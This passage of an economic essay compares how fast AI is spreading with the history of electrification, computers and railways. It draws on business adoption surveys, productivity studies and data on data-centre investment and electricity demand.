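|---|---|---|
| Energy systems | Coal, from 5 to 50 percent of the world's fuel | 60 years |
| General-purpose technologies | Electric motors in American factories, from 10 to 90 percent of their final share | just under 30 years |
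| General-purpose technologies | Computers, from the microprocessor to faster productivity growth | 24 years |
| Consumer software | Instagram's first million users | 2.5 months |
| New kinds of worker | A capable newcomer settling into a job | weeks to years |

The Instagram figure comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such numbers are irrelevant because early users will try an app that others are talking about, and two months is too short for anybody to rebuild their work around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes the same view, that the right benchmark is deep integration into the economy rather than sign-ups. It also reports the reply that a lag before the economic gains is to be expected, since past transformative technologies had one too.

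Oliviahelens prefers to compare AI with search engines, social media and smartphones, which took off in years. Her deeper objection is that AI may belong to no existing class of technology, because earlier technologies gave people better tools to use with their minds, while AI does some of the thinking. She writes that the slowness of institutions is evidence about the institutions, not about what they are adopting. That is true, but the speed of adoption depends partly on institutions, so their record is still relevant to a forecast. The historian Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), describes the way people are taking up generative AI as so normal that it is boring.

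Crawford's readers also compared AI to a new worker. An educated, enterprising immigrant looks for an opening without waiting for the economy to reorganise, and may be earning within weeks. The comparison suits an agent that can find its own work, which AI could not do in 2024. But even a skilled immigrant may need years to requalify as a doctor. The comparison also describes one person joining an economy full of people, whereas millions of artificial workers arriving at once would be a different event with no good precedent.

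Theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually do everything a person can do. That question explains much of the disagreement about how much work will be left for people. It explains less of the disagreement about timing, because the legal and institutional obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would still apply to such a system.

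Narayanan and Kapoor are selective about which historical comparisons they use. They reject numerical estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe partly because no useful class of past events exists to base them on, yet they treat electrification as a guide to AI's diffusion. These positions are consistent if diffusion depends mostly on firms and governments, which have a long record of adopting machines, but less so if AI itself starts to do the adopting.

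Even once the class of technologies is settled, the measured length of a transition depends on the date chosen as its start. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares several technologies by stage. Electricity had its breakthrough in 1879–82 and what the paper calls its first usable product, the power line from Niagara Falls, in 1896. The personal computer had its breakthrough in 1971, its first usable product in 1977, and a mass standard, the IBM PC, in 1981. AI had its breakthrough in 2012 with the image-recognition program AlexNet, its first usable product in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, and its mass standard in 2022 with ChatGPT. AI and the personal computer therefore both took ten years to get from breakthrough to mass standard. The paper concludes that AI's diffusion at work has been fast but not without precedent.

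With these dates, we can convert "decades" into calendar years. Productivity growth sped up in 1995 for computers and in 1915 or 1919 for electricity. If AI followed the computer's timetable, its speedup would come in 2036 or 2037, counting from any of the three stages. On electricity's timetable, it would come between 2038 and 2042, counting from the first usable product, or between 2045 and 2052, counting from the breakthrough. Two precedents and a few plausible starting dates therefore give estimates up to 16 years apart, without accounting for differences between AI and the earlier technologies.

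### AI on each predictor of speed

One can assess AI on the characteristics that went with fast or slow diffusion in the past, such as capital cost, instead of choosing one class.

| Characteristic | Where AI stands | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Upfront cost to the user | Low for anyone with a computer; higher for a firm that has to rework its data and software | Faster |
| Unit size and lifetime | Small purchases, and developers replace models often | Faster |
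| Ease of trying it | Anyone can test it in minutes | Faster |
| Gain to the user | Large in some work, such as programming; unclear in much else | Mixed |
| Other things that must change | Few for personal use; many in a hospital or a court | Mixed |
| Standardised or customised | One model serves everybody, but firms adapt it to their own work | Mixed |
| Who adopts it | Both individuals and firms | Slower |
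| Whether it replaces something | Often a program, a routine or a worker | Slower |
| Size of the eventual market | Most of the economy | Slower |

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because some of them overlap and all the characteristics that Greene and colleagues tested together explain less than a third of the variation in speed. The expected speed also depends heavily on how AI is classified. It belongs both to digital technologies and to technologies adopted by both individuals and firms, and the median turnover time for the latter is more than twice that for digital technologies.

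The characteristics in the table that favour speed mostly concern a single person or office starting to use AI, while those that favour delay mostly concern the whole economy. This pattern is more useful than the total. Capital cost alone would suggest that AI will spread quickly everywhere, and market size alone would suggest that it will spread slowly everywhere. Together, the predictors suggest very uneven progress, with some tasks changing in a few years and the institutions around them taking much longer.

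The gain to the user probably matters most and is also the hardest to forecast because it changes as AI improves. It also depends on wages, as it did with tractors, because AI mainly saves labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that competition could push firms harder towards automation as AI gets cheaper. But it also reports that some economists think AI able to do nearly every task could reduce wages substantially. Lower wages would then weaken the reason to replace the remaining workers.

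## Surveys and usage records of AI adoption

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so there are four years of data on how fast generative AI (AI that produces text, pictures or computer code) has spread. Recent estimates of the share of American businesses using AI range from a quarter to more than half, mainly because researchers count different firms and different kinds of use. Few researchers measure how much work people do with AI.

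### How many firms use AI

The U.S. Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. It surveys about 200,000 of them every two weeks from a panel of 1.2 million (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). At first it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that 3.7 percent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 percent in late 2025. This wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions" instead, and the share rose to 17.3 percent. By early October 2026 it was 24.6 percent, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

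Later that month an executive order required the Bureau to call the technology "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that people used to call it AI. The new name seems to have made little difference so far.

Four other sources estimate AI adoption among firms. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, examines what its customers buy. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the yearly survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) gives figures from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

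| Source | Sample | What counts as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | US businesses with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 25.0% (to 1 November 2026) |
| Ramp | Over 85,000 US businesses on Ramp | Paying for AI that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people, answering for their organisations | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May–June 2026) |
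| OECD, in Gibson | Firms with ten or more employees | Any use | 20% (2025) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives | The firm actively uses AI | 69% (early 2026) |

Ramp's figure rose by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September, and *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) puts it at 56.8 percent for October. Ramp's customers may be keener on AI than other firms, which the company calls a fair criticism. Ramp argued that the Census Bureau's old question was too abstract and missed many users, but the Bureau has since broadened the question and its figure is still less than half of Ramp's. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) points out that Ramp's data also miss some users, because they don't cover free tools or AI features inside other software.

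Firm size explains much of the remaining difference. Willison's chart of Census data shows about 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees using AI by October 2026, compared with 21 to 24 percent of those with fewer than 50. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that more than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in yearly revenue, so we should expect McKinsey's adoption figure to be very high.

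Even within Census Bureau data, the AI adoption rate depends heavily on how it is measured. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper covering November 2025 to January 2026, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in a business function, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted share is 41 percent if adoption instead means that any worker at the firm uses AI for a work task.

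Federal Reserve staff compared three surveys from about the same time, according to a summary by TechInformed. About 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted it. All three figures could be true because they count different things. A company with 1,000 staff, ten of whom use AI, adds one firm to the first count, ten people to the second and 1,000 to the third.

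### AI beside the personal computer and the internet

Household surveys avoid the problem of deciding when a whole firm has adopted AI. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 and found that 45 percent used generative AI in late 2024. The figure rose to 54.6 percent the next year, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. Bick, Blandin and Deming also found that, counting from each technology's first mass-market product, workers had taken up AI about as fast as the personal computer, and people in general had taken it up faster than either the personal computer or the internet.

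AI use at work has probably moved ahead of computer use at the same stage since then. In late 2024, 27 percent of employed people had used AI for work in the previous week, and by the second quarter of 2026 nearly 40 percent had, according to Poleg, who follows the same survey. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, gives comparable figures for computers, which 24.6 percent of employed adults used at work in 1984 and 49.8 percent in 1997. If the rise was steady, computers reached 40 percent in the early 1990s, about ten years after the IBM PC, while AI came close to that level in three and a half years.

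The survey questions weren't identical. A typist in 1984 also could not use a computer until an employer bought one, whereas most AI users already had a computer. The difference in adoption speed is what one would expect if equipment costs had slowed the spread of computers.

### How much they use it

A firm that uses AI for anything is like a factory that owns one electric motor, which might drive a fan while a steam engine drives the looms. The closest equivalent to electricity's share of factory horsepower is the share of work that people do with AI.

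Most firms that use AI don't use it widely. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 57 percent of them use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds use it only to help with tasks, not to take them over. Yotzov and colleagues find that more than two thirds of executives regularly use AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) finds the same pattern in data on individual tasks. The share of workers using AI is at least a fifth in more than 80 percent of occupations and for more than 40 percent of job tasks, but it is at least half in only 40 percent of occupations and for less than 3 percent of tasks. AI has thus reached almost every kind of job without becoming the usual way to do most of the work.

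Spending on AI is very uneven. By Kharazian's figures, the median firm that paid for AI in October 2026 spent $16.32 per employee that month, while the median among the top 1 percent of these firms was $10,200 per employee. These top spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. One percent of businesses account for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in the data. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department.

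However, growth in spending understates growth in use because AI keeps getting cheaper. Between late September and late October, Ramp's customers increased their spending on tokens (the units of text that AI developers charge for) by 9 percent and their token use by 37 percent.

Hours of use would become a poor measure if AI agents did much of their work unattended, because a program that answers customers all weekend takes up nobody's working time. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for such work in Ramp's records and found that firms' token use was steady from Monday to Friday and dropped sharply at weekends, like their other card spending. This suggests that, as of November 2026, people were still directing most of the work, though it doesn't rule out agents that run for hours after someone starts them on a weekday.

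### AI on the timetable of the electric motor

Comparisons between AI adoption and electrification differ greatly depending on whether they count users or hours of use. At the start of 2026, about 18 percent of American firms used AI. The closest comparable figure for electricity is the share of North Carolina cotton mills that used any, which rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. If the rise followed a logistic curve, the mills reached 18 percent in about 1912 and 32 percent, the employment-weighted figure for AI, in about 1915.

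The executives' 1.5 hours, however, are just under 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Electricity's share of the power driving factory machinery was under 1 percent in 1889 and 5 percent in 1899, so it passed 4 percent around 1898.

| Measure | AI, start of 2026 | Electricity was at the same level in |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms with any use | 18% | about 1912 |
| The same, weighted by employment | 32% | about 1915 |
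| Share of the work | just under 4% | about 1898 |

Comparing the share of firms using AI with electricity's share of horsepower would mix the two measures and make AI look about nine years further along than it is, since electricity's share reached 18 percent in about 1907. The 1898 date is rough, because executives may not be typical and time spent using a chatbot doesn't measure how much work it does. But even if AI's true share were 8 percent, the equivalent date would only move to about 1902.

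(Goldschlag's figures for electricity, 9 percent of manufacturing horsepower in 1909 and 53 percent in 1929, look lower than Devine's 25 and 78 percent. They probably count only electricity bought from utilities. Factories made their own for 64 percent of their motor capacity in 1909, and the remaining 36 percent of Devine's 25 is 9.)

AI is spreading among firms much faster than electricity did among those mills. The rise from 17.3 to 24.6 percent between November 2025 and October 2026 implies a turnover time of a little under 9 years, if every firm eventually uses AI. Answers to the older, narrower question imply slightly over 8 years. The mills, which were quick by the standards of the time, took about 20 years.

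It is much less clear whether the depth of use is growing faster. Factories took about 15 years from the first electric motors in 1883 to reach the 4 percent mark. AI took three years if counted from ChatGPT, which makes it about five times as fast, but 13 or 14 if counted from the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, which makes hardly any difference from electric motors. Poleg describes the share of work hours involving generative AI as rising slowly.

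### Where the curve might flatten

Four years of data are too few to determine how many firms will eventually use AI, because they fit both a curve that rises to all firms and one that levels off at half. If all firms eventually adopt it, the Census figures put AI at an early stage, with its fastest growth still to come. If only half do, the same figures imply a turnover time of about 6.5 years, and adoption is already at the midpoint of its curve, where growth begins to slow.

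Attempts to identify the plateau in AI adoption early have failed. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of Census data in which AI use at the largest firms had fallen from about 14 to 12 percent, and Gizmodo reported that adoption was declining. On the broader question, use at firms of this size then rose from around 30 percent in February 2026 to 40 percent in October. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* instead overstates adoption, describing the share of businesses using AI as rapidly approaching 100 percent when 43 percent of Ramp's customers bought no AI in October.

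Firms seem to know their own plans for the next few months. Around the start of 2026, their answers implied that 22 percent would be using AI within six months, and in late June 21.7 percent were. But that accuracy doesn't help predict adoption by firms that have not yet thought of a use for AI. Among people aged 55 to 74 in OECD countries, only 14 percent reported using generative AI in 2025, although 87 percent used the internet, and 43 percent of older adults said they saw no need for it. Some of them will change their minds as the products improve, but nobody can tell how many from a curve fitted to the people who adopted first.

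The depth of use can also change without affecting the count of users. In June 2026, customer service teams made less than 1 percent of the AI purchases that Ramp could assign to a department, and in October they made 13.3 percent. A company that already paid for a coding assistant in June and had added AI to its help desk by October counts as one adopter in both months. Similarly, a factory that switched from group drive to a motor on every machine had already been using electricity for years.

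### Productivity so far

The most useful overview is a Federal Reserve staff paper of November 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Carollo, Crane and colleagues. They find that adoption is growing fast, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effects on jobs and national productivity are small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they attribute this mostly to causes that predate generative AI. They still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects eventually.

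The economist Alex Imas is more optimistic about the recent data. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026), he wrote that a large upward revision to the national figures showed signs of gains from AI. Both views could be partly right, since something else may have started the pickup and AI may have added to it later. The timing supports Carollo and colleagues' view of the main cause, because productivity growth rose before many firms used AI seriously.

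In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not changed productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years, though on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Tabarrok cites a similar result from the Census Bureau, in which 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their number of employees in the past six months.

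Eighty percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey said AI had made them more productive, but only 37 percent said it had added to their organisation's profits before interest and tax. The latter figure was about the same as a year earlier, even though the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling it up had grown from 38 to 44 percent. People may overestimate how much time they save. Rinehart (2026) also told a Senate committee that AI can lower the quality of work on tasks it isn't good at, which would cancel some of the gains elsewhere.

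Light use of AI would keep its effect on national productivity small even if the individual gains were real. Suppose people use AI for 4 percent of their working hours and get a third more done in those hours. Output per hour rises by about 1.3 percent, or 0.4 percentage points a year if it takes three years. Productivity growth varies by more than that from year to year for unrelated reasons, so the gain would be hard to see in national figures, just as electric motors had no visible effect on them in 1898.

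### The productivity J-curve

Some economists expect productivity to fall before it rises. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology must spend time and money on new routines, training and data. Accountants and statisticians mostly record this as a cost, although the firm is building something that will be useful for years.

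Measured productivity is too low while firms reorganise around AI and too high when they later benefit. Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a day. If ten of them are assigned to redesign the work around AI, output falls to 90, and measured productivity drops by 10 percent because the redesign doesn't count as output. If the ten return to their usual jobs a year later and the firm produces 115 units, productivity appears to rise by more than a quarter, but part of that rise is the delayed return on the redesign.

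The best direct test comes from Kristina McElheran and colleagues, who used Census data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025) found that factories became less productive and less profitable soon after adopting AI, and that older businesses suffered most. Among surviving businesses, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others. This is good evidence that the early dip is real, but the later rise is less certain because the comparison excludes businesses that failed. The data also predate ChatGPT and cover industrial AI, which often had to work with factory machinery, so a law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions may have a much smaller dip.

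Losses at older businesses fit the history of factory electrification, which was easiest for firms with no old plant. New businesses also seem to adopt AI sooner, but mostly because of when AI products appeared. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* finds that 10 percent of small firms founded in 2025 had paid for AI within six months, while an older group took more than six years to reach that share. For most of those six years, there was little AI worth buying.

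Evidence on generative AI is weaker. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at American firms and found that measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains they perceived. The J-curve predicts this gap, but it would also appear if the executives were too optimistic. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that firms using AI more broadly, and investing more in the changes around it, report better commercial performance, whereas the J-curve's dip should make at least some of them look worse. This comparison can't settle whether the dip exists, because successful firms can better afford to experiment.

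McKinsey's figures have the same weakness. About 6 percent of respondents say that AI has had a significant effect and accounts for at least 5 percent of their organisation's profits. These organisations tend to redesign their work around AI, as factories did with electric motors in the 1920s, instead of adding it to existing routines. The redesign may not have caused the profits, since well-run companies are probably better at both redesigning work and making money.

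The J-curve also can't explain much of the missing productivity gain at present, because a large dip requires a lot of reorganisation and most firms have done very little. A company that spends $16 a month per employee on AI and uses it in two departments has made no large hidden investment that could raise productivity later. Light use is the simpler explanation for such firms, and they won't see gains until they use AI for more of their work.

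## The capital and electricity that AI needs

If firms come to use AI for much more of their work, someone will have to build the data centres that run it and the power stations that supply them. This complicates the case against comparing AI with energy, which rests partly on the idea that AI needs little new equipment because people already own computers and phones. Those devices send most AI requests to data centres, and companies are spending so much on building data centres that economists compare them with nineteenth-century railway promoters.

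### What the suppliers spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in the whole year. With Oracle included, the five firms spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and will spend about $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). The 2027 figure is an estimate from contracts and leases, because none of the firms has announced a budget for that year.

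Wachter and Wachter put the 2026 total at 2.4 percent of American GDP. That overstates AI's share, because the firms build worldwide and Amazon's spending includes warehouses for its retail business. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, counts only investment inside the United States and attributes to AI only the computer purchases above the 2015–2022 trend. By this measure, AI infrastructure took about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The four largest firms' spending rose by more than half between the first and third quarters, so the share may have reached about 1.3 percent by the third quarter.

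| Investment | Year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | 7.3% |
| American railroads before the Civil War | 1854 | 2.6% |
| American electrification | 1920s | 4% (doubtful) |
| American telecommunications | late 1990s | about 1.5% |
| AI infrastructure in the United States | early 2026 | 0.8% |
| Five firms' worldwide spending, against US GDP | 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% |

The British figure comes from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, a study of the railway mania of the 1840s. The figure for American railroads comes from the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026). The historian Liaquat Ahamed gives a similar range, 2 to 3 percent, for the American railroad boom of the 1870s (Ahamed (2026)). The electrification figure is much less reliable. Aigazine credits it to Melius Research, which also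 puts AI spending in 2025 at nearly 2 percent of GDP, while Wachter and Wachter's already generous measure gives 1.2 percent. Melius may have overstated electrification spending too.

AI is therefore capital-intensive, though investment in it has so far been a smaller share of the economy than investment in the railways was. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) point out in *Financing the AI boom* that the Japanese commercial property boom of the 1980s and the Australian mining boom of the 2000s were each more than five times as large, relative to GDP, as AI investment in mid-2025.

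### What the spending says about speed

Some economists treat this investment as evidence that AI will change the economy quickly, since the firms making it know the technology well and risk bankruptcy if profits don't follow. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI would have to become about 2.7 times as productive as before the boom for the spending planned up to 2027 to break even. That would add roughly 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. If further jumps of the same size follow, the gain in their model is up to 58 points.

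The calculation shows what the builders must believe if they are investing sensibly, but investors do not always do so. Railway investors in the 1840s paid for so many lines that revenue per mile fell by about a quarter between 1845 and 1848, by Odlyzko's figures, and he argues that they could have foreseen this from published information. Rivalry can also push firms to build too much. *Progress and peril* (2026), from the BIS, the bank that serves the world's central banks, suggests that AI companies may be overspending because each expects only a few companies to win. It also notes that some now borrow because their spending has exceeded their cash.

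However, a financial crash wouldn't necessarily slow the technology. When railway shares collapsed, the companies mostly finished the lines they had started, because an abandoned line earned nothing. Britain's network grew from 2,441 miles in 1845 to 6,621 in 1850, though many of its investors lost their savings.

### How much electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, or around 3 percent of world demand. World use in 2025 was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7 percent. These totals include data centres that do no AI work. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* predicts that electricity use by data centres specialising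 in AI will triple by 2030.

Data centres' electricity use is growing fast from a small base. It rose 17 percent in 2025, but data centres accounted for only about a twelfth of that year's growth in world electricity use. By Ember's figures, the world's solar panels produced roughly 640 terawatt-hours more in 2025 than in 2024, which is more than the 465 terawatt-hour increase projected for data centres over five years.

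The strain on electricity grids is mostly local. The IEA reports that an ordinary data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts and a large AI centre can draw more than 100. The largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households. Developers tend to build near one another, close to big cities or wherever they can find power and land, so a few regional grids have to supply much of the new demand.

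Smil said in a 2026 webinar, summarised in Fundación Bankinter's *Vaclav Smil*, that the most cited scenarios for AI require the United States to add about 50 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2030, and the world about 100. A city of a million people in a rich country uses roughly one gigawatt around the clock, so the American addition would match the electricity use of about fifty such cities.

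Smil's worldwide figure looks high beside the IEA's extra 465 terawatt-hours a year, which averages 53 gigawatts, about half of what he cites. Part of the gap is expected, because a power system needs more capacity than its average load. But he may also have been quoting more aggressive scenarios, and he called forecasts five years ahead highly speculative. He expects chips to become more efficient by an unknown amount and a good part of the predicted demand to turn out to be hype.

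Smil doubts that anyone can supply 50 gigawatts by 2030. He thinks solar and wind power are too intermittent without far more storage, and that restarting old nuclear plants would help only a little. Many technology companies hope for mass-produced small modular reactors, but none yet operates commercially in the West. He assumes each would supply 50 megawatts, so the United States would need a thousand of them. That leaves gas turbines, which he describes as mature machines that engineers can install in months.

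### What takes longest to build

Installing a gas turbine may take months, but manufacturers had order backlogs of three to five years in early 2026, according to BIS. That figure is for turbines that drive compressors in gas-export plants, but power companies probably face similar waits, since the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also lists gas turbines among the bottlenecks for data centres.

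| What suppliers need | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| A data centre | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbines | 3–5 years on order |
| Transformers, a grid connection or a new transmission line | up to about 6 years |
| More output of memory chips and advanced chip packaging | up to about 6 years |

Given these times, a company can finish a data centre before the local utility can connect it. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* gives the time for a data centre, and the ranges in the last two rows come from the scale on which the IEA plots bottlenecks. Packaging is the step in which manufacturers join processors and memory into a single unit.

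*The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that power supply, not chip supply, now limits how fast companies can add computing. CSIS uses this to argue for emergency federal action on electricity. But electricity can't be the only limit. Carollo and colleagues find that prices of memory chips and other data-centre inputs have jumped because demand exceeds what factories can make. Companies would have less reason to bid up chip prices if they didn't have the electricity to run the chips.

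In the United States, power is probably the tightest constraint on the largest new sites, with memory chips close behind. These shortages already have some effect. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion, to $170 billion, because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Despite the investment boom, the IEA has kept its projection for 2030 close to the one it made in 2025 because of the bottlenecks.

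These waits are all much shorter than the 50 to 75 years Smil allows for building the infrastructure for a new fuel. Data centres run on ordinary electricity, so utilities only have to extend a system they already know how to build. Each new power line or turbine order delays AI by years, and these delays could add up if demand keeps growing faster than supply.

### Who pays, and for how long

Mansfield found that large investments slow adoption, but he measured what the adopter had to invest. With AI, most of the capital cost falls on the supplier. Carollo and colleagues describe a handful of AI developers that build data centres or lease them from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. An accountancy firm can subscribe to a chatbot without financing any of this, whereas many early electric factories had to generate their own power.

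The supplier can still pass its costs on to the customer through the price, or limit use when there isn't enough computing for everyone. But a firm that pays by the month can try the service before committing much money and stop if it isn't useful, whereas a factory owner who had put up a new building for electric drive could not return it.

AI also differs from a fuel in how it improves. Engineers often had to build a new steam engine to use a better design, but a developer can load a better model onto existing chips. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient every year. At that rate, models would become 15 times as efficient in two and a half years, a gain that took steam engines about two centuries.

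The chips themselves improve more slowly. Computing power per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years, according to Epoch AI research that CSIS cites. Much of the progress therefore needs no new plant. (Developers do need huge numbers of chips to train the new models in the first place, and some of the best new models also take more computing to run.)

Smil's point that owners won't abandon equipment with decades of life left applies to the power stations that serve data centres, but much less to the computers in those data centres. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that AI computers can become uncompetitive within a few years even if they still work, while the buildings and power systems stay useful much longer. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees use the rule of thumb that equipment makes up three quarters of a data centre's cost and the building one quarter.

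AI equipment has a short life, so old chips won't hold back a new generation of AI for long, but the industry has to keep raising money just to stay the same size. Suppose a company spends $75 billion on data-centre equipment that lasts five years and $25 billion on buildings that last forty. It must set aside $15 billion a year to replace the equipment and about $0.6 billion for the buildings. The owner of $100 billion of power stations that last forty years must set aside only $2.5 billion a year. If investors lost interest in AI, the chips would soon be out of date, whereas Britain's railways were still carrying passengers long after the railway mania.

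### Heavy use and physical work

Kennedy (2026) argues in *AI Is Infrastructure, Not Software* that AI now depends on substations, chip factories and building permits and therefore "inherits infrastructure's tempo". The piece is opinion without data and doesn't distinguish between building AI systems and using them. But Kennedy is right that AI differs from ordinary software. Another copy of a spreadsheet program costs its maker almost nothing, while every answer from an AI model uses computing time and electricity, so heavy use requires more equipment and power.

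Efficiency gains have so far only partly offset this. The energy needed for each AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, according to Enlit World, an energy-industry publication, but the IEA still expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030. More people are using AI, and they are giving it longer tasks, especially when they use agents. Similarly, British manufacturers in the nineteenth century installed far more steam power as it became cheaper.

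The amount of new computing capacity AI needs depends heavily on how quickly its software becomes more efficient. Suppose people go from using AI in 4 percent of their working hours to 40 percent, and each of those hours takes ten times as much computing because agents do more of the work. Demand for computing would then rise a hundredfold. By a rough calculation, the chips now in use could meet that demand after a little over four years if models became three times as efficient every year, but only after more than sixteen if efficiency doubled every two and a half years. People will probably use some of the gains to run better models, so suppliers will have to keep adding capacity at either rate.

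If data centres' share of the world's electricity kept rising at the rate projected up to 2030, it would reach 10% in about 2041. The need to build power stations could then hold back AI for a decade or more, and Smil's argument about scale would apply much better than it does now.

Automating physical work requires the adopter to buy machines. An AI system can draft a contract on a computer the lawyer already owns, but it can't clean an office or lay bricks without a robot. Manufacturers would first have to build factories to make the robots, and then cleaning and construction companies would have to buy and maintain the robots and fit them into buildings designed for people. The history of electric motors and tractors is a good guide to this kind of adoption. Wachter and Wachter mention research suggesting that growth from AI could eventually stall if physical production doesn't keep up,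 though they consider the strength of this effect highly uncertain.

### A factory and an office

A hypothetical factory in the early 1900s illustrates the difference in the adopter's cost. It has 100 workers who earn $500 a year each, and a 100-horsepower steam engine drives its machines. The owner wants a motor on every machine. Engineers found that individual motors required at least five times as much total capacity as shared motors, so the factory needs 500 horsepower, which costs $10,000 at $20 per horsepower. A new building and new machine tools cost another $40,000.

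A hypothetical office in 2026 has 100 employees, who cost $60,000 a year each. In the first month, it spends $16.32 per employee on AI, the median among Ramp's customers that pay for AI. Every employee spends a week learning to use AI, and ten spend half a year redesigning the work.

| | Factory | Office |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly payroll | $50,000 | $6,000,000 |
| Motors, or the first month of AI | $10,000 | $1,632 |
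| Building and tools, or staff time | $40,000 | about $415,000 |
| Total as a share of payroll | 100% | 7% |

The factory owner has to spend a year's wages before benefiting from the new layout, while the office spends about three and a half weeks' wages. Apart from the ratio of motor capacity and the price of AI, the figures behind this comparison are round numbers chosen for illustration. A reader could reasonably double or halve any of them, and the gap would still be large.

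The factory and the office differ even more in what they spend money on than in how much they spend. Nearly all of the factory's money goes on things the owner has to buy, while almost all of the office's goes on staff time. Cheaper AI would therefore hardly reduce the cost of adopting it properly, though a system that needed less training and redesign would. The factory could also have started cheaply by putting one 100-horsepower motor on the old shaft for $2,000, or 4 percent of payroll, but many owners found that this achieved little.

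AI can become expensive after adoption. If the office spent as much as the median firm in Ramp's top 1 percent, $10,200 per employee each month, it would pay over $12 million a year, twice its payroll. But it would still pay for computing as it used it, so it would worry much less about raising money in advance than about whether the work was worth the price.

### Which stages need capital

Developing the leading models and supplying their computing require a great deal of capital and depend on construction that cannot be shortened to months. Trying AI or using it lightly in an office requires hardly any new capital from the user. Reorganising office work takes a lot of staff time but little equipment, so its pace depends mainly on people and institutions. Automating physical work requires a great deal of capital from both the supplier and the adopter, and is the part of AI's spread that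 most resembles past energy transitions.

Heavy use of AI in offices falls between these cases, because customers need little equipment but suppliers must expand to serve them. A shortage of chips or power would slow it by raising prices or forcing limits on use. The small group of firms that spend thousands of dollars per employee each month would suffer first, while a firm that spends $16 per employee would barely be affected.
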